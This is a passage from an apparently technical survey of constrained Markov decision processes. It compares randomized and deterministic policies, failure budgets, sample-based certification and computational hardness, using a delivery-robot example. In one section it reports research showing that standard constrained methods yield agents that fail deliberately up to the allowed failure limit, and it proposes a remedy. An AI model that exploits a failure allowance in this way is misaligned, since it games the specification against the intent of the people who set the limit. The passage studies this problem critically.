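Main and Randour (2025), in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, ask how much randomness such specifications require. They consider agents that randomize only once, before the run. If every payoff has a finite expected value under every policy, a mixture of finitely many deterministic policies can match any policy's expected payoffs exactly. If the expected values are always well defined but may be infinite, a finite mixture can come as close as desired. In both cases, d + 1 deterministic policies are enough for d payoffs, though they may need memory.

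The probability of satisfying a temporal-logic property always meets the stronger condition, because each run's payoff is either 1 or 0. Main and Randour illustrate the result with a commuter who can cycle or try to catch a train during a strike. The commuter wants a more than 90% chance of arriving within 40 time units and an average journey below 27. No deterministic policy achieves both, but a mixture of "always take the train" and "try the train twice, then cycle" does.

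The delivery robot has two payoffs, reward and violation, so by this result three deterministic policies are always enough. The earlier bound for one budget was two because it concerned optimal policies, which lie on the edge of the region of achievable pairs. Main and Randour prove that a point on the edge of such a region needs at most two policies when the region is the convex hull of a closed and bounded set.

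The finiteness condition matters because, in one of their examples, every deterministic policy either reaches a target with finite total reward or never reaches it and collects infinite reward. A randomized policy can reach the target with probability one and still have infinite expected reward. Finite mixtures can approach this combination but never attain it.

Main and Randour also prove that randomization is unnecessary when the payoffs have a strict order of priority, again assuming finite expectations. If the robot must first maximize the probability of keeping the rule, and may consider reward only to break ties, some deterministic policy does at least as well as any randomized one. They conclude that in many cases randomization helps only to balance payoffs against each other. The delivery robot randomizes because its budget lets it trade some compliance with the rule for more reward.

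### A coin between two actions

A vehicle that can steer at any angle has infinitely many actions, so the counting argument for finite linear programs does not apply directly. Shen and colleagues study this case under a stricter constraint than an overall budget. From every safe state, the probability of staying safe for the next T steps must be at least 1 − α. They prove that, under continuity conditions, some optimal policy chooses between just two actions in each state by flipping a possibly biased coin, where the actions and the bias may depend on the state. The same result holds when the constraint is instead a single limit on the expected discounted number of unsafe steps.

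The idea behind the proof is geometric. For a given state, the best value that a single action can achieve at each level of risk forms a curve. Randomizing over actions gives weighted averages of points on this curve, so the best achievable values follow the shape of a string stretched tightly over the top of it. Every point on the string either touches the curve or lies on a straight piece between two points of the curve, so two actions are enough. If α is zero, both actions must have zero risk, and the agent can take the better one.

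Flipping a coin helps where the string lies above the curve, which includes anywhere the curve is strictly convex. To test this, Shen and colleagues simulated a point moving toward a goal past two danger zones, with random disturbances to its motion. At a violation probability of 17%, the mean reward was 0.8667 for their deterministic policy and 1.8259 for the flipping policy. The deterministic policy had to go around because the shortcut between the zones was too risky to take every time. The flipping policy sometimes took the shortcut and otherwise went around more cautiously. Its advantage disappeared at about 22%, where the shortcut was safe enough for the deterministic policy to take on every run.

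They used existing algorithms to train policies at various cost limits on the Safety Gym benchmark, where simulated robots must reach goals without hitting obstacles, and then combined the policies in pairs. Flipping a coin to choose between two policies raised the reward at the same expected cost only where the curve of reward against cost was convex.

Their theory for such pairs averages rewards and violation probabilities over whole runs, which fits an agent that picks one policy before the run. In Safety Gym, the agent instead flipped a coin at every step, and the alarm example showed that flipping once and flipping at every step can require different probabilities. The gains there are therefore supported by the measurements, not by the theorem. The coin's bias was also fixed, and Shen and colleagues leave training a state-dependent bias to future work.

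### Certifying a limit from samples

An engineer who does not know the transition probabilities has to check the limit from data. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, develop a method for constraints of the form "the discounted total cost exceeds d with probability at most δ". They keep track of how much of the allowance d remains. The probability q that the agent will exhaust it then satisfies a recursion:

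q(s, b, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) q(s′, b′, h + 1),

where s is the state, b the remaining allowance, h the time step and a the action that the policy takes. The sum runs over next states s′, and b′ is the allowance left after paying for the action. At the final step, q is 1 if the allowance has run out and 0 otherwise.

The learner estimates each P from samples, but at every step of the recursion it uses the worst transition probabilities consistent with the data. It also rounds costs up and the allowance down. If the resulting bound is at most δ, the policy meets the limit with high confidence. The guarantee covers every deterministic policy in the class at once, including one the learner picks after seeing the data.

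Up to logarithmic factors, Lu and Yi show that the number of samples needed grows as

|S| |A| × [1 / ((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1 / ((1 − γ)ρ²)],

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, ε is the tolerated loss of reward, and ρ is a safety margin below δ. The result assumes that each action has only a few possible next states and that a solver can find the best certified policy. Lu and Yi do not claim that the solver runs in polynomial time, so here the limit is checkable without necessarily being easy to optimize under.

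Lu and Yi tested their method on a simulated power grid with a battery, where the total overload could exceed 0.3 on at most 15% of runs. A cruder way to enforce this limit is to cap the expected overload at 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045, because the average would be above 0.045 if more than 15% of runs exceeded 0.3. But the cap also rules out some policies that meet the original limit. The best mixture under the cap had a return of 4.45525, while the best deterministic policy under the original limit had a return of 4.46376, about 0.2% more. With 5,000 samples per state-action pair, their method found this deterministic policy in all 60 trials.

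For randomized policies they use a second algorithm, which ends with a test on fresh runs. Applied to a limit of 5% with a margin of one percentage point and 95% confidence, their formula requires

2 ln(2 / 0.05) / 0.01² ≈ 74,000 runs,

and the policy passes only if it breaks the rule on at most 4.5% of them. A policy that uses its whole budget, as the delivery robot's does, would almost never pass. An engineer who has to demonstrate compliance this way must leave part of the budget unused.

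### From "always" to a number

An engineer can verify that the robot keeps the rule with probability 0.95, but this does not test whether 0.95 is an acceptable reading of the rule's "always". Somebody chose that number, and such choices can be very loose. Shen and colleagues report results at 17% violations, and Lu and Yi allow 15%. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, let a simulated delivery robot fail on 40% of runs. These are test problems, but they show that the mathematics works equally well with limits that nobody would accept as a reading of "always".

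A defender of the view can reply that an uncertain world imposes some failure rate anyway, and that people can at least dispute a published number. The formalism also doesn't force anyone to choose 0.95. Etessami and colleagues show how to decide whether a policy satisfies a property with probability one, using graph search alone. If the person with authority over the rule knows this and still chooses 0.95, then the rule allows a failure rate of at most 5%, and the robot complies with it. This reply is convincing where such a person exists and understood the choice. If an engineer picked the number to make the optimization work, the robot complies with the specification, but it remains an open question whether it complies with the rule.

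Even an authorized failure limit can lead to the wrong behavior if the person who set it meant it to cover accidents. Schmid and colleagues show that when failed runs have low cost, standard methods produce policies that fail deliberately, up to the limit. In their small example, one action has zero cost and always fails, while the other has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. If the required success probability is 25%, the only optimal policy chooses each action with probability 50%. The agent therefore fails deliberately in half of its runs, although always trying would double its success rate.

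Their delivery robot behaves similarly. It has to reach a target with probability 0.6 using as little driving effort as possible, and under the standard formulation it sometimes stays near the start. In the simplest environment, average effort was 0.96 in failed runs and 16.38 in successful ones. Schmid and colleagues propose minimizing only the effort in successful runs. Average effort in failed runs then rose to 6.85, because the robot failed while trying to reach the target, and average effort in successful runs was 16.23. In an environment with more scattered obstacles, effort in successful runs fell from 9.21 to 7.04.

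They don't reject trade-offs altogether. Letting a building get a little too warm in summer may be worth the energy saved, because the building can cool down again. But an airline gains nothing from the fuel saved when an airplane crashes. Their remedy keeps the overall limit and changes what the agent optimizes. The robot in the corridor would no longer get credit for the gain from entering, so it would have no reason to enter. The remedy is therefore compatible with the view, but it also shows that two policies within the same limit can differ in a way that matters to engineers.

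### The person in the corridor on urgent runs

The robot waits during ordinary runs, but that is little comfort to someone who works in the corridor only during urgent runs and so never sees it comply.

Someone who holds this view can answer that the limit was a promise only about the robot's runs as a whole. That is a reasonable answer to people who are equally likely to be present on any run, since each of them faces a 5% chance of a violation. It fails for the person above, who faces a 100% chance, because limiting the overall probability of a violation does not restrict which runs contain the violations.

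The better reply is that the specification was incomplete, and that the engineer should add a requirement for the people it left out. Suppose the engineer keeps the overall limit and adds a rule that the robot may enter on at most 5% of urgent runs. The problem is still a linear program. The solution is now to enter on 5% of urgent runs, which uses 0.002 of the budget, and on 80% of busy runs, which uses the remaining 0.048. The expected gain falls from 1.3 to 0.54, and the people who work in the corridor during busy runs now have much the same complaint that people there during urgent runs had before.

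## The view that a compliant agent must not randomize

The robot with the 5% budget enters the corridor on one busy run in six. Someone who works there during busy runs has a different complaint, which is that nobody can say in advance which runs those will be. Some researchers would reject such a policy however low its violation probability. They usually require a deterministic policy in addition to a budget. Belzner and Wirsing, for example, require a safety rule to hold with at least a given probability, and define the task as finding a deterministic, memoryless policy that achieves this.

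Their reasons are mostly about engineering. Turning them into a view about compliance requires adding that an agent follows a rule only if people can predict what it will do and tell afterwards why it did it.

### Reasons for requiring a deterministic policy

In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári writes that in many applications randomization is "just too hard to sell". If a die decides what each visitor to a website sees, people will ask who is accountable for the result, whether anyone can reproduce it and how to explain it. The same questions arise in autonomous driving. Pseudorandom numbers would help with reproducibility, because an engineer who stores the generator's starting value can replay a run, but Szepesvári thinks accountability and explainability would remain problems. For example, the delivery robot's designer can justify the probability of 1/6 by pointing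 to the budget, but if a worker asks why the robot entered on this busy run and not the previous one, the designer can only point to the roll of the die.

*Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues, 2019) gives three more examples. Randomization makes failures harder to reproduce and therefore to debug, it is unpopular in medicine, and every unit of a product should have the same design. The last point counts against assigning each robot the cautious or the bold policy at random.

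McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, asks readers to imagine a self-driving car that randomly changes lanes. With a single budget constraint, the best policy needs to randomize in at most one state, but a car might enter that state many times per trip.

McMahan also says that deterministic policies help several agents coordinate. Suppose two robots must take the same one of two routes, and each flips its own fair coin. They take different routes half the time. *Towards a formalization of teamwork with resource constraints* (Paruchuri, Tambe and colleagues, 2004) studies teams that maximize expected reward while limiting expected resource use. It attributes this kind of miscoordination to randomization, but it also transforms the problem so that even randomized policies avoid it. The two robots could also avoid it by sharing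 one coin flip, so coordination is a weaker reason for banning randomization than it first seems.

Other researchers appeal to safety. Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs*, call random actions "often prohibitive in practice", especially where safety is critical. Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, say that real-world problems often require determinism for reliability, safety and traceability. Savas and colleagues make the more modest argument that stationary deterministic policies need little computation.

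These works all give their reasons briefly, mostly to motivate an algorithm. They argue plausibly that randomization causes trouble but don't establish how much.

### The reward lost

The loss from determinism is easier to measure. With a budget of 0.05, the best deterministic robot enters only on urgent runs and gains 1.2, while a randomized robot can gain 1.3. Urgent runs make up 4% of all runs, so with a budget of 0.03 the deterministic robot cannot enter even on those. It always waits and gains nothing, while a randomized robot can enter on three in four urgent runs and gain 0.9.

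| Budget | Best deterministic gain | Best randomized gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.05 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 0.09 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 0.50 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

The loss depends on where the budget falls between two efficient deterministic policies. The best randomized policy is equivalent to a mixture of a cautious policy within the budget and a bold one above it. An engineer who may not randomize can always fall back on the cautious policy, so

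loss ≤ (weight of the bold policy) × (gain of the bold policy − gain of the cautious policy).

At a budget of 0.05, the bound is 1/6 × (1.8 − 1.2) = 0.1, which equals the robot's actual loss. At a budget of 0.03, the bold policy has a weight of 3/4 and enters on urgent runs, while the cautious policy never enters. The bound is 3/4 × 1.2 = 0.9, which again equals the actual loss.

In general, no fixed percentage limits the loss from ruling out randomization. Szepesvári notes that it can be as large as the difference between the best and the worst policy. In the two-state example with L and R, the only permitted deterministic stationary policy earns the least of any stationary policy that meets the constraint. Likewise, at a budget of 0.03, the delivery robot's only permitted deterministic policy gains nothing.

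If there is a single budget and some policy can meet it, then a deterministic policy can meet it too, because minimizing one expected cost is an ordinary MDP, which has a deterministic optimal policy. This can fail when there are two requirements. In the two-target example from Etessami and colleagues, only a randomized policy can meet the specification.

(Determinism also makes the best policy harder to compute. On the other hand, it costs nothing under some other constraints, such as those in *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (2011), where randomizing can only raise resource costs.)

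### Replacing the coin with memory

An agent that may not flip a coin can often use randomness from the environment instead, provided it remembers enough. In the variation where the robot stands at the corridor entrance and the alarm stops with probability 1/2 after each wait, the robot can follow a deterministic policy of waiting k times and entering only if the alarm is still sounding. This policy breaks the rule with probability (1/2)ᵏ, which is 0.0625 for k = 4 and about 0.031 for k = 5. By counting waits, the robot can therefore use more than half of a violation budget of 0.05, but not all of it.

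Delgrange and colleagues give an example with the same arithmetic. An agent can achieve a probability of (1/2)ᵏ either by taking an action with that probability or by taking it only after k steps. The deterministic version needs memory that grows with k, so no fixed amount is enough for every target.

Still, a little memory can make deterministic policies much better. In another of their examples, an agent wants to reach two targets. A deterministic policy without memory can reach each with probability 0.7, or reach one for certain and the other never. A deterministic policy that treats its first visit to one state differently from later visits reaches one target for certain and the other with probability 0.8. On a scheduling benchmark, they also found that deterministic policies with two memory states and a single switch between them came noticeably closer to the best randomized policies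 than deterministic policies without memory did.

Randomization can also replace memory. Suppose a patrol robot must keep visiting two rooms that open off the same hall. Without memory or randomization, it picks the same door every time. One bit of memory lets it alternate, and choosing at random lets it visit both rooms infinitely often with probability one. *Trading memory for randomness* (Chatterjee, De Alfaro and Henzinger, 2004) shows that randomization can replace memory in this way for a broad class of such long-run objectives in MDPs. Engineers who ban randomization may therefore have to add memory.

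Memory within a run doesn't help the delivery robot, because the robot makes its only choice at the start. But it could keep a count across runs and enter on every sixth busy run. Over many runs, this uses the same 5% budget and earns the same average gain of 1.3. Anyone who knows the count can also predict the next entry.

### Replacing the coin with an irrelevant detail

A clock can replace the die just as the battery charge did earlier. If busy runs are equally likely to begin at any second of the minute, the robot can enter when the seconds reading is below 10. (For a probability of 1/2, it could check whether the reading is even.)

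Choosing by the clock is less robust than rolling a die, though, because the clock's result depends on when the run starts. If a dispatcher starts every run exactly on the minute, the robot enters on every busy run and its violation probability rises to 0.10.

When the robot reads the clock, busy runs split into 60 smaller types, each making up 0.1% of all runs, and the robot enters on ten of them. With a finer description of the state, each type uses less of the budget, so a deterministic robot has to leave less of it unused. The limit is an atomless model, in which no single state has positive probability, either at the start or after any action. Feinberg and Piunovskiy prove that in such a model, if rewards and costs are bounded, then for any policy, even one that randomizes and uses the whole history, some deterministic stationary policy has the same expected discounted totals.

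In a finite model, randomizing can achieve results that no deterministic policy achieves. The delivery robot without a clock has only eight deterministic policies (enter or wait on each of three types), which give eight pairs of violation probability and gain. Randomizing among these policies can achieve any pair in the polygon between those points. In an atomless model, deterministic policies already achieve every pair that randomized policies can.

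The proof depends on moving gradually from one deterministic policy to another. In a finite model, changing the action in one state can make the totals jump. In an atomless model, Feinberg and Piunovskiy connect any two deterministic policies by a path along which the totals change continuously. If there is only one total, it takes every value between those at the two ends of the path. They extend this to several totals by induction on the number of totals.

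The theorem also covers undiscounted totals, which matter for a rule assessed once per run, if runs end soon enough. The expected length of a run must have a single upper bound across all policies, and the expected time remaining after step n must shrink to zero as n grows, at a rate that holds for every policy.

Rozada and colleagues consider the atomless assumption mild because physical systems with continuous states usually have some noise. With Gaussian disturbances, the probability of landing on any exact point is zero. But the starting state must also vary, so a robot that begins every run in exactly the same position doesn't meet the assumption. If the assumption holds and some deterministic policy meets the constraint with some margin, they prove that the best deterministic policy reaches the lowest ceiling a fine can set. The delivery robot without a clock reaches only 1.2, below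 its ceiling of 1.3.

Montenegro and colleagues use randomness during training, when the agent needs it to explore, and switch it off before deployment. They add noise either to each action or to the parameters of the policy, and prove under certain assumptions that the policy without the noise converges to the best deterministic one. Removing the noise makes sense if it serves only exploration, but it would be a mistake to remove a coin flip that the budget requires. With a budget of 0.08, the delivery robot should enter on two busy runs in three. If an engineer replaced the coin flip with its likelier outcome, the robot would enter on every busy run and its violation probability would be 0.10.

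### What a ban on randomization secures

Even if a clock could replace the die, a defender of the ban can reply that people can predict, replay and audit a deterministic violation, even a planned one. An auditor who reads "urgent: enter" in the delivery robot's policy can object before anyone deploys it. After deployment, a single recorded entry by a deterministic robot on a busy run proves that something has gone wrong. The randomized robot sometimes enters on busy runs even when it works correctly, so one such entry does not prove a fault. If a fault doubled its probability of entering on busy runs from 1/6 to 1/3, its violation probability would rise to 0.06, above the budget. To detect that change with an error rate of about 5% in each direction, an auditor would need to watch roughly 70 busy runs, which would take nearly 1,200 runs in all.

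Predictability also helps the people in the corridor. If the robot is predictable, its manager can tell them to leave whenever an urgent run begins. If the robot randomizes, the manager can only tell them on a busy run that the robot might come in.

The clock policy provides only some of these benefits. An engineer with a record of the clock can replay and audit every run. But a worker who can't see the clock is no better off than with a die, and "the seconds reading was 7" is no better an explanation than "the die came up 1". The same is true of a pseudorandom generator with a stored starting value, which is also deterministic. So Szepesvári's worries about accountability and explainability apply to some deterministic policies too.

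To address those worries, a ban on randomizing would have to require the same action in all situations that differ only in irrelevant details. The delivery robot would then have to act on the type of run alone, which brings back the losses in the table. Under the atomless theorem, a deterministic policy avoids the loss because it can depend on any detail of the state, relevant or not. An engineer can therefore have determinism with little or no loss of reward, or choices that people can predict and explain from the relevant facts, but often not both.

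Neither version of the ban prevents planned violations. At a budget of 0.05, the robot that acts only on the type of run still enters on every urgent run, like the randomized robot. The ban stops only the randomized robot's entries on busy runs, which were a fifth of its total entries. At a budget of 0.10, the ban changes nothing, because the best policy is already deterministic and enters on every urgent and every busy run. Predictability doesn't prevent violations either, since a robot that entered on every run would be even easier to predict.

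Banning randomization can even make it harder to protect the people most at risk. Under the earlier requirement that the robot enter on at most 5% of urgent runs, a randomized robot could still gain 0.54. A deterministic robot whose choice depends only on the type of run must enter on all urgent runs or none, so it has to wait on all of them. The constraints also rule out entering on all busy runs or all ordinary runs, so it gains nothing.

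## The computational cost of requiring a deterministic policy

Banning randomization can reduce the robot's reward, and it also makes the best policy harder to find. Linear programming can find the best policy in polynomial time if the robot may flip coins. No known method finds the best deterministic policy in polynomial time in every case, and there is good reason to believe that none exists.

### Packing whole items

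The robot's problem is a version of the knapsack problem, in which a hiker with a weight limit packs the most valuable set of items. Each type of run is an item. Its weight is the share of runs of that type, its value is that share times the gain from entering, and the weight limit is the budget. A robot that flips coins can pack a fraction of an item by entering on only some runs of a type. In this fractional version, packing items in order of value per unit of weight, highest first, is always best, which is why the robot put urgent runs before busy ones. A deterministic robot that sees only the type of run must pack each item whole or leave it out. In this 0-1 version, packing in the same order may not give the most valuable set.

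Suppose the budget is 0.05 and entering gains something on only three types of run:

| Type of run | Probability | Reward gained by entering |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.030 | 20 |
| B | 0.025 | 18 |
| C | 0.025 | 18 |

Type A has the highest gain per violation. A robot that enters on all A runs gains 0.6 and has 0.02 of the budget left, which is too little for all B runs or all C runs. It does better to wait on A runs and enter on B and C runs, which uses exactly 0.05 and gains 0.9. (With a coin, it would enter on all A runs and 80% of B runs and gain 0.96.)

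Three types allow eight deterministic policies, few enough to compare by hand, but sixty types allow more than 10¹⁸. Even then, the problem is easy if every probability is a whole percentage, because the robot's designer can go through the types one by one and keep a table of the highest gain possible with 0%, 1%, and so on up to 5% of runs. But the table gets wider as the probabilities get more precise, and ten more decimal digits make it ten billion times as wide.

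A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check once someone has found them. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. The 0-1 knapsack problem is NP-hard. For constrained MDPs, the difficulty depends on the number of budgets and on whether the engineer wants the best policy or just one that stays within them:

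| Task | One budget | Two or more budgets |
|---|---|---|
| find any policy, or the best one, with randomization allowed | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| find any deterministic policy within the budgets | polynomial time | NP-hard |
| find the best deterministic policy within the budgets | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The entries apply to budgets on expected cost, with either a single discount factor throughout or no discounting. They hold for both stationary and history-dependent deterministic policies.

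With one budget, it is easy to find a deterministic policy that stays within it, if one exists, by minimizing the expected cost. Finding the best such policy is hard because any knapsack problem can be written as a constrained MDP. McMahan's construction has n states in a row. In state i the agent either packs item i, for a reward of vᵢ and a cost of wᵢ, or leaves it, and then moves to state i + 1. Nothing in this process is random, so under a deterministic policy each state has only one possible history, and remembering it cannot improve the policy.

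### Two budgets and a subset-sum problem

Even finding a deterministic policy that meets two budgets at once is hard. Delgrange and colleagues use the subset-sum problem to prove this for stationary policies. That problem is to decide whether some of the numbers in a given list of whole numbers add up to a target.

For example, suppose the numbers are 3, 5, 8 and 9, which total 25, and the target is 14. From the start state, the agent moves at random to one of four states, one for each number, with probabilities 3/25, 5/25, 8/25 and 9/25. It then chooses between two final states, g₁ and g₂. The specification requires it to reach g₁ with probability at least 14/25 and g₂ with probability at least 11/25. These add up to 1, so the agent must meet both exactly. It can do so by choosing g₁ in the states for 5 and 9, because 5 + 9 = 14.

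If the target is 15, the agent must reach g₁ with probability 0.6. No subset of the four numbers adds up to 15, so no deterministic policy works. A randomized agent can meet the target by choosing g₁ with probability 0.6 in every state.

In general, a deterministic policy meets the specification exactly when the subset-sum problem has a solution. A fast way to find such policies would therefore solve every subset-sum problem quickly, and subset sum is NP-hard. The example could also describe a robot with two routes, each of which breaks a different rule, and budgets of 0.56 for one rule and 0.44 for the other. To find out whether the robot can stay within both budgets without randomizing, its designer has to solve the subset-sum problem.

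The problem is just as hard for history-dependent policies, because the agent makes only one choice per run and remembering the history does not help. For stationary policies, Delgrange and colleagues also show that the problem is in NP, because a computer can quickly evaluate a proposed policy. That argument does not apply directly to history-dependent policies, which can be too long to write down.

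### A reduction that depends on stationary policies

Feinberg's *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (2000) had already connected constrained MDPs to another hard problem, the Hamiltonian cycle problem. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network of one-way streets that visits every junction exactly once and returns to its start. Deciding whether a network has one is NP-hard.

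*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a short version of the argument. The junctions are the states, and the streets leading out of a junction are its actions. The agent starts at junction s₀ and earns 1 each time it leaves s₀ and nothing otherwise. If it returns to s₀ every m steps, its discounted total is

1 + γᵐ + γ²ᵐ + … = 1 / (1 − γᵐ).

If the agent never returns to s₀, the total is 1. Suppose there are N junctions, and two constraints, a lower bound and an upper bound, fix the total at 1 / (1 − γᴺ). A stationary deterministic agent must then return to s₀ every N steps. It always leaves a junction by the same street, so if it visited another junction twice before returning to s₀, it would loop forever without getting back. It must therefore visit all N junctions once before returning, which makes its route a Hamiltonian cycle.

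This argument fails for deterministic agents with memory. One counterexample has four junctions, s₀, a, b and c, with streets from s₀ to a, from a to b and s₀, from b to a, and from c to a. No street leads into c, so there is no Hamiltonian cycle. With γ = 1/2, the required total is 16/15. A stationary deterministic agent either turns back from a to s₀ every time, for a total of 4/3, or goes on to b and never returns, for a total of 1. But an agent that remembers whether it has just been to b can repeat the route s₀, a, b, a, s₀, which returns every four steps and gives a total of exactly 16/15. A randomized agent can get the same expected total by choosing before the run either to turn back every time, with probability 1/5, or never to return, with probability 4/5.

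So a deterministic policy with memory can meet a specification that no deterministic stationary policy can. The subset-sum example shows that the problem is still hard in general when policies can use memory.

Requiring a stationary policy can make the problem computationally hard even when randomization is allowed. Feinberg showed that finding the best stationary policy is NP-hard when different constraints have different discount factors. This could affect an engineer who discounts reward but not violations, unless the state includes a clock.

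### Mixed-integer programs

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and engineers often solve NP-hard problems anyway. They usually use a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For the delivery robot, this means that x, y and z, the probabilities of entering on ordinary, busy and urgent runs, must each be 0 or 1.

Solvers work by branch and bound. They first drop the whole-number requirement, which is the same as allowing randomization and so gives a ceiling on the gain. The robot's ceiling is 1.3, with y = 1/6. The solver then splits the problem in two:

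- With y = 1, the violation probability is at least 0.06, which is over the budget.
- With y = 0, the robot could use the spare 0.01 on one in ninety ordinary runs, so the ceiling falls to 1.24.

The solver next splits the y = 0 case on x and rules out x = 1, because ordinary runs are far too common. That leaves x = 0 and z = 1, with a gain of 1.2, and completes the proof that no deterministic policy does better. In the worst case, the solver needs exponentially many splits.

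For longer problems, Dolgov and Durfee (2005), in *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs*, turned the search for the best stationary deterministic policy into such a program. As Schmalz and Trevizan, in *Finding Optimal Deterministic Policies for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, explain it, the program keeps the linear program over the occupancy measure n(s, a) and adds a switch d(s, a) for every action:

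- d(s, a) is 0 or 1,
- Σₐ d(s, a) ≤ 1 for every state s,
- n(s, a) ≤ M × d(s, a) for every state and action.

At most one action per state can have its switch on, and the agent can never take an action whose switch is off. The constant M must be at least as large as any expected number of visits the best policy might need.

With discounting, M is easy to find because the total discounted number of visits is 1 / (1 − γ). Without discounting, an agent that can go back and forth between two states can visit them any number of times. Schmalz and Trevizan prove a bound for deterministic policies that always reach a goal eventually. If p is the smallest positive transition probability and k is the number of non-goal states, then M = (1/p)ᵏ is large enough, and some problems require an M that large. With p = 0.1 and k = 20, M is 10²⁰.

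When M is as large as 10²⁰, a solver may treat a switch set to one billionth as off, even though that value still allows the action up to 10¹¹ times. The supposedly deterministic policy may then randomize. If M is too small, the program can miss the best policy or report that none exists. One of Schmalz and Trevizan's remedies replaces M with a constraint that at most one n(s, a) in each state may be positive, which standard software supports.

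### How large a problem exact methods can solve

Delgrange and colleagues tested mixed-integer programs on 13 benchmarks from scheduling, planning and communication protocols. Many of these have more than 10¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ stationary deterministic policies, too many to check one by one. They also wanted the whole set of efficient trade-offs, to within a given precision, which is harder than finding one policy. Their implementation for the model checker Storm solved a series of mixed-integer programs, each of which either found a new trade-off or ruled out a region of possible trade-offs.

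These are some of the running times at a precision of 1% of each objective's range, with a limit of two hours:

| Benchmark | Objectives | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| job scheduling | 3 | 17 | 3 seconds |
| job scheduling | 3 | 117 | 34 minutes |
| power management | 2 | 1,272 | 17 seconds |
| power management | 2 | 1,696 | 82 seconds |
| drone planning | 2 | about 200,000 | 7 minutes |
| drone planning | 2 | about 400,000 | 59 minutes |
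| mutual exclusion | 3 | 1,795 | over 2 hours |

The number of states is a poor predictor of solution time. A drone problem with 200,000 states took less time than a scheduling problem with 117. Tightening the precision from 1% to 0.1% increased the solution time for the smaller power-management problem from 17 seconds to over five minutes, and the larger one exceeded the time limit.

The same programs can find deterministic policies with some memory. Delgrange and colleagues pair every environment state with each of K memory states and let the agent choose its next memory state along with its action. A stationary deterministic policy in this larger model is a deterministic policy with K memory states in the original. The larger model has up to K² times as many state-action pairs, so this approach is practical only for small K.

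Another exact method, by Hong and Williams, first finds the fines for violations that give the lowest ceiling on gain. It then lists deterministic policies from highest to lowest net gain after those fines, until no later policy can beat the best one found within the budget. At a fine of 10, the delivery robot's cautious and bold policies come first, each netting 0.8. The cautious one is within the budget and gains 1.2 before fines. The next policies net 0, so no remaining policy within the budget can gain more than 0 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, and the search can stop.

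The list can be very long when several constraints interact. Schmalz and Trevizan compared this listing method with their own, which solves mixed-integer programs only for the part of the model that promising policies can reach. On a printer-control problem with tight limits on both failures and the use of certain components, the listing method solved none of 30 trials within 30 minutes each. Two versions of their method solved all 30, in an average of 33 and 17 seconds. When they removed both limits, the listing method solved every trial in about 21 seconds and theirs solved none. The listing method did better overall on search-and-rescue problems with a single fuel budget. Exact search is therefore often practical, but a problem's size alone is not enough to predict which method will work, or whether any will.

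### Giving up a little reward

An engineer who accepts a slightly suboptimal policy can get a guarantee on the running time. McMahan's 2024 algorithm gives this guarantee for deterministic policies under a single budget, in problems with a fixed number of steps H. The algorithm resolved a question that had been open for nearly 25 years.

The algorithm looks for the minimum cost of earning a given reward, instead of maximizing reward within a cost budget. If it could do this for every reward level, it could choose the highest level whose minimum cost is within the budget. The algorithm has three main parts.

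**Value demands.** The algorithm attaches to each state s a demand v, meaning that the agent must earn at least v in expectation from there on. When the agent takes an action a, it also divides the demand among the possible next states, giving each next state s′ its own demand v(s′) such that

r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ≥ v.

Demands here count only the reward the delivery robot gains by entering. Before it learns the type of run, the robot can meet a demand of 1.2 by setting a demand of 30 on urgent runs and 0 on the others, because 0.04 × 30 = 1.2. The violation probability is then 0.04. To meet a demand above 1.2 and up to 1.8, it must also enter on busy runs, which raises the violation probability to 0.10. The highest demand it can meet within a budget of 0.05 is therefore 1.2.

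Dividing a demand among the next states is itself a knapsack problem, since the robot is choosing the types of run on which to earn its reward. The algorithm considers the next states in sequence and tracks only the total reward assigned so far. If two sets of choices for the ordinary and busy runs assign the same total, it needs to keep only the one with the lower cost.

**Rounding.** The number of different totals could still be exponential, so the algorithm rounds them, along with the demands, down to multiples of

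δ = ε / (H(S + 1) + 1),

where S is the number of states and ε is the reward the engineer is willing to lose. The errors add up over both steps and next states, which is why δ has to shrink as H and S grow.

Because the algorithm rounds rewards but not costs, the policy it returns never exceeds the budget. Its reward is within ε of the best that any deterministic policy can achieve. If no policy fits the budget, the algorithm correctly reports this. If each run that breaks the rule incurs a single cost of 1, a budget of 0.05 therefore keeps the probability of a violation at or below 0.05, with no added margin of error.

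The policy is generally history-dependent, because the agent may reach the same state with different demands depending on what happened earlier. The agent uses the demand as its memory. An engineer who needs a stationary policy can't use this guarantee.

The running time is at most proportional to

H⁷ S⁵ A R³ / ε³,

where A is the number of actions and R the size of the largest reward. This is polynomial but can be enormous. With 10 steps, 100 states, 2 actions, rewards up to 1 and ε = 0.1, it comes to 2 × 10²⁰. The real running time may be much shorter, since the formula covers the worst case, but the mixed-integer programs have the better record on large models so far.

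The guarantee also requires that R grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. A second version avoids this assumption by rounding to powers of a fixed number instead of to equal steps. It requires non-negative rewards and comes within a fraction ε of the best reward. McMahan notes that some assumption of this kind is necessary because, without one, the algorithm would approximate knapsack problems more closely than is possible in polynomial time.

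### Giving up a little of the budget

With two budgets, the 2024 approach cannot work in general, because finding any deterministic policy within both is NP-hard. McMahan's 2025 algorithm therefore allows the policy to exceed each budget by up to ε, but the policy it finds has at least as high a reward as the best policy that stays within the budgets.

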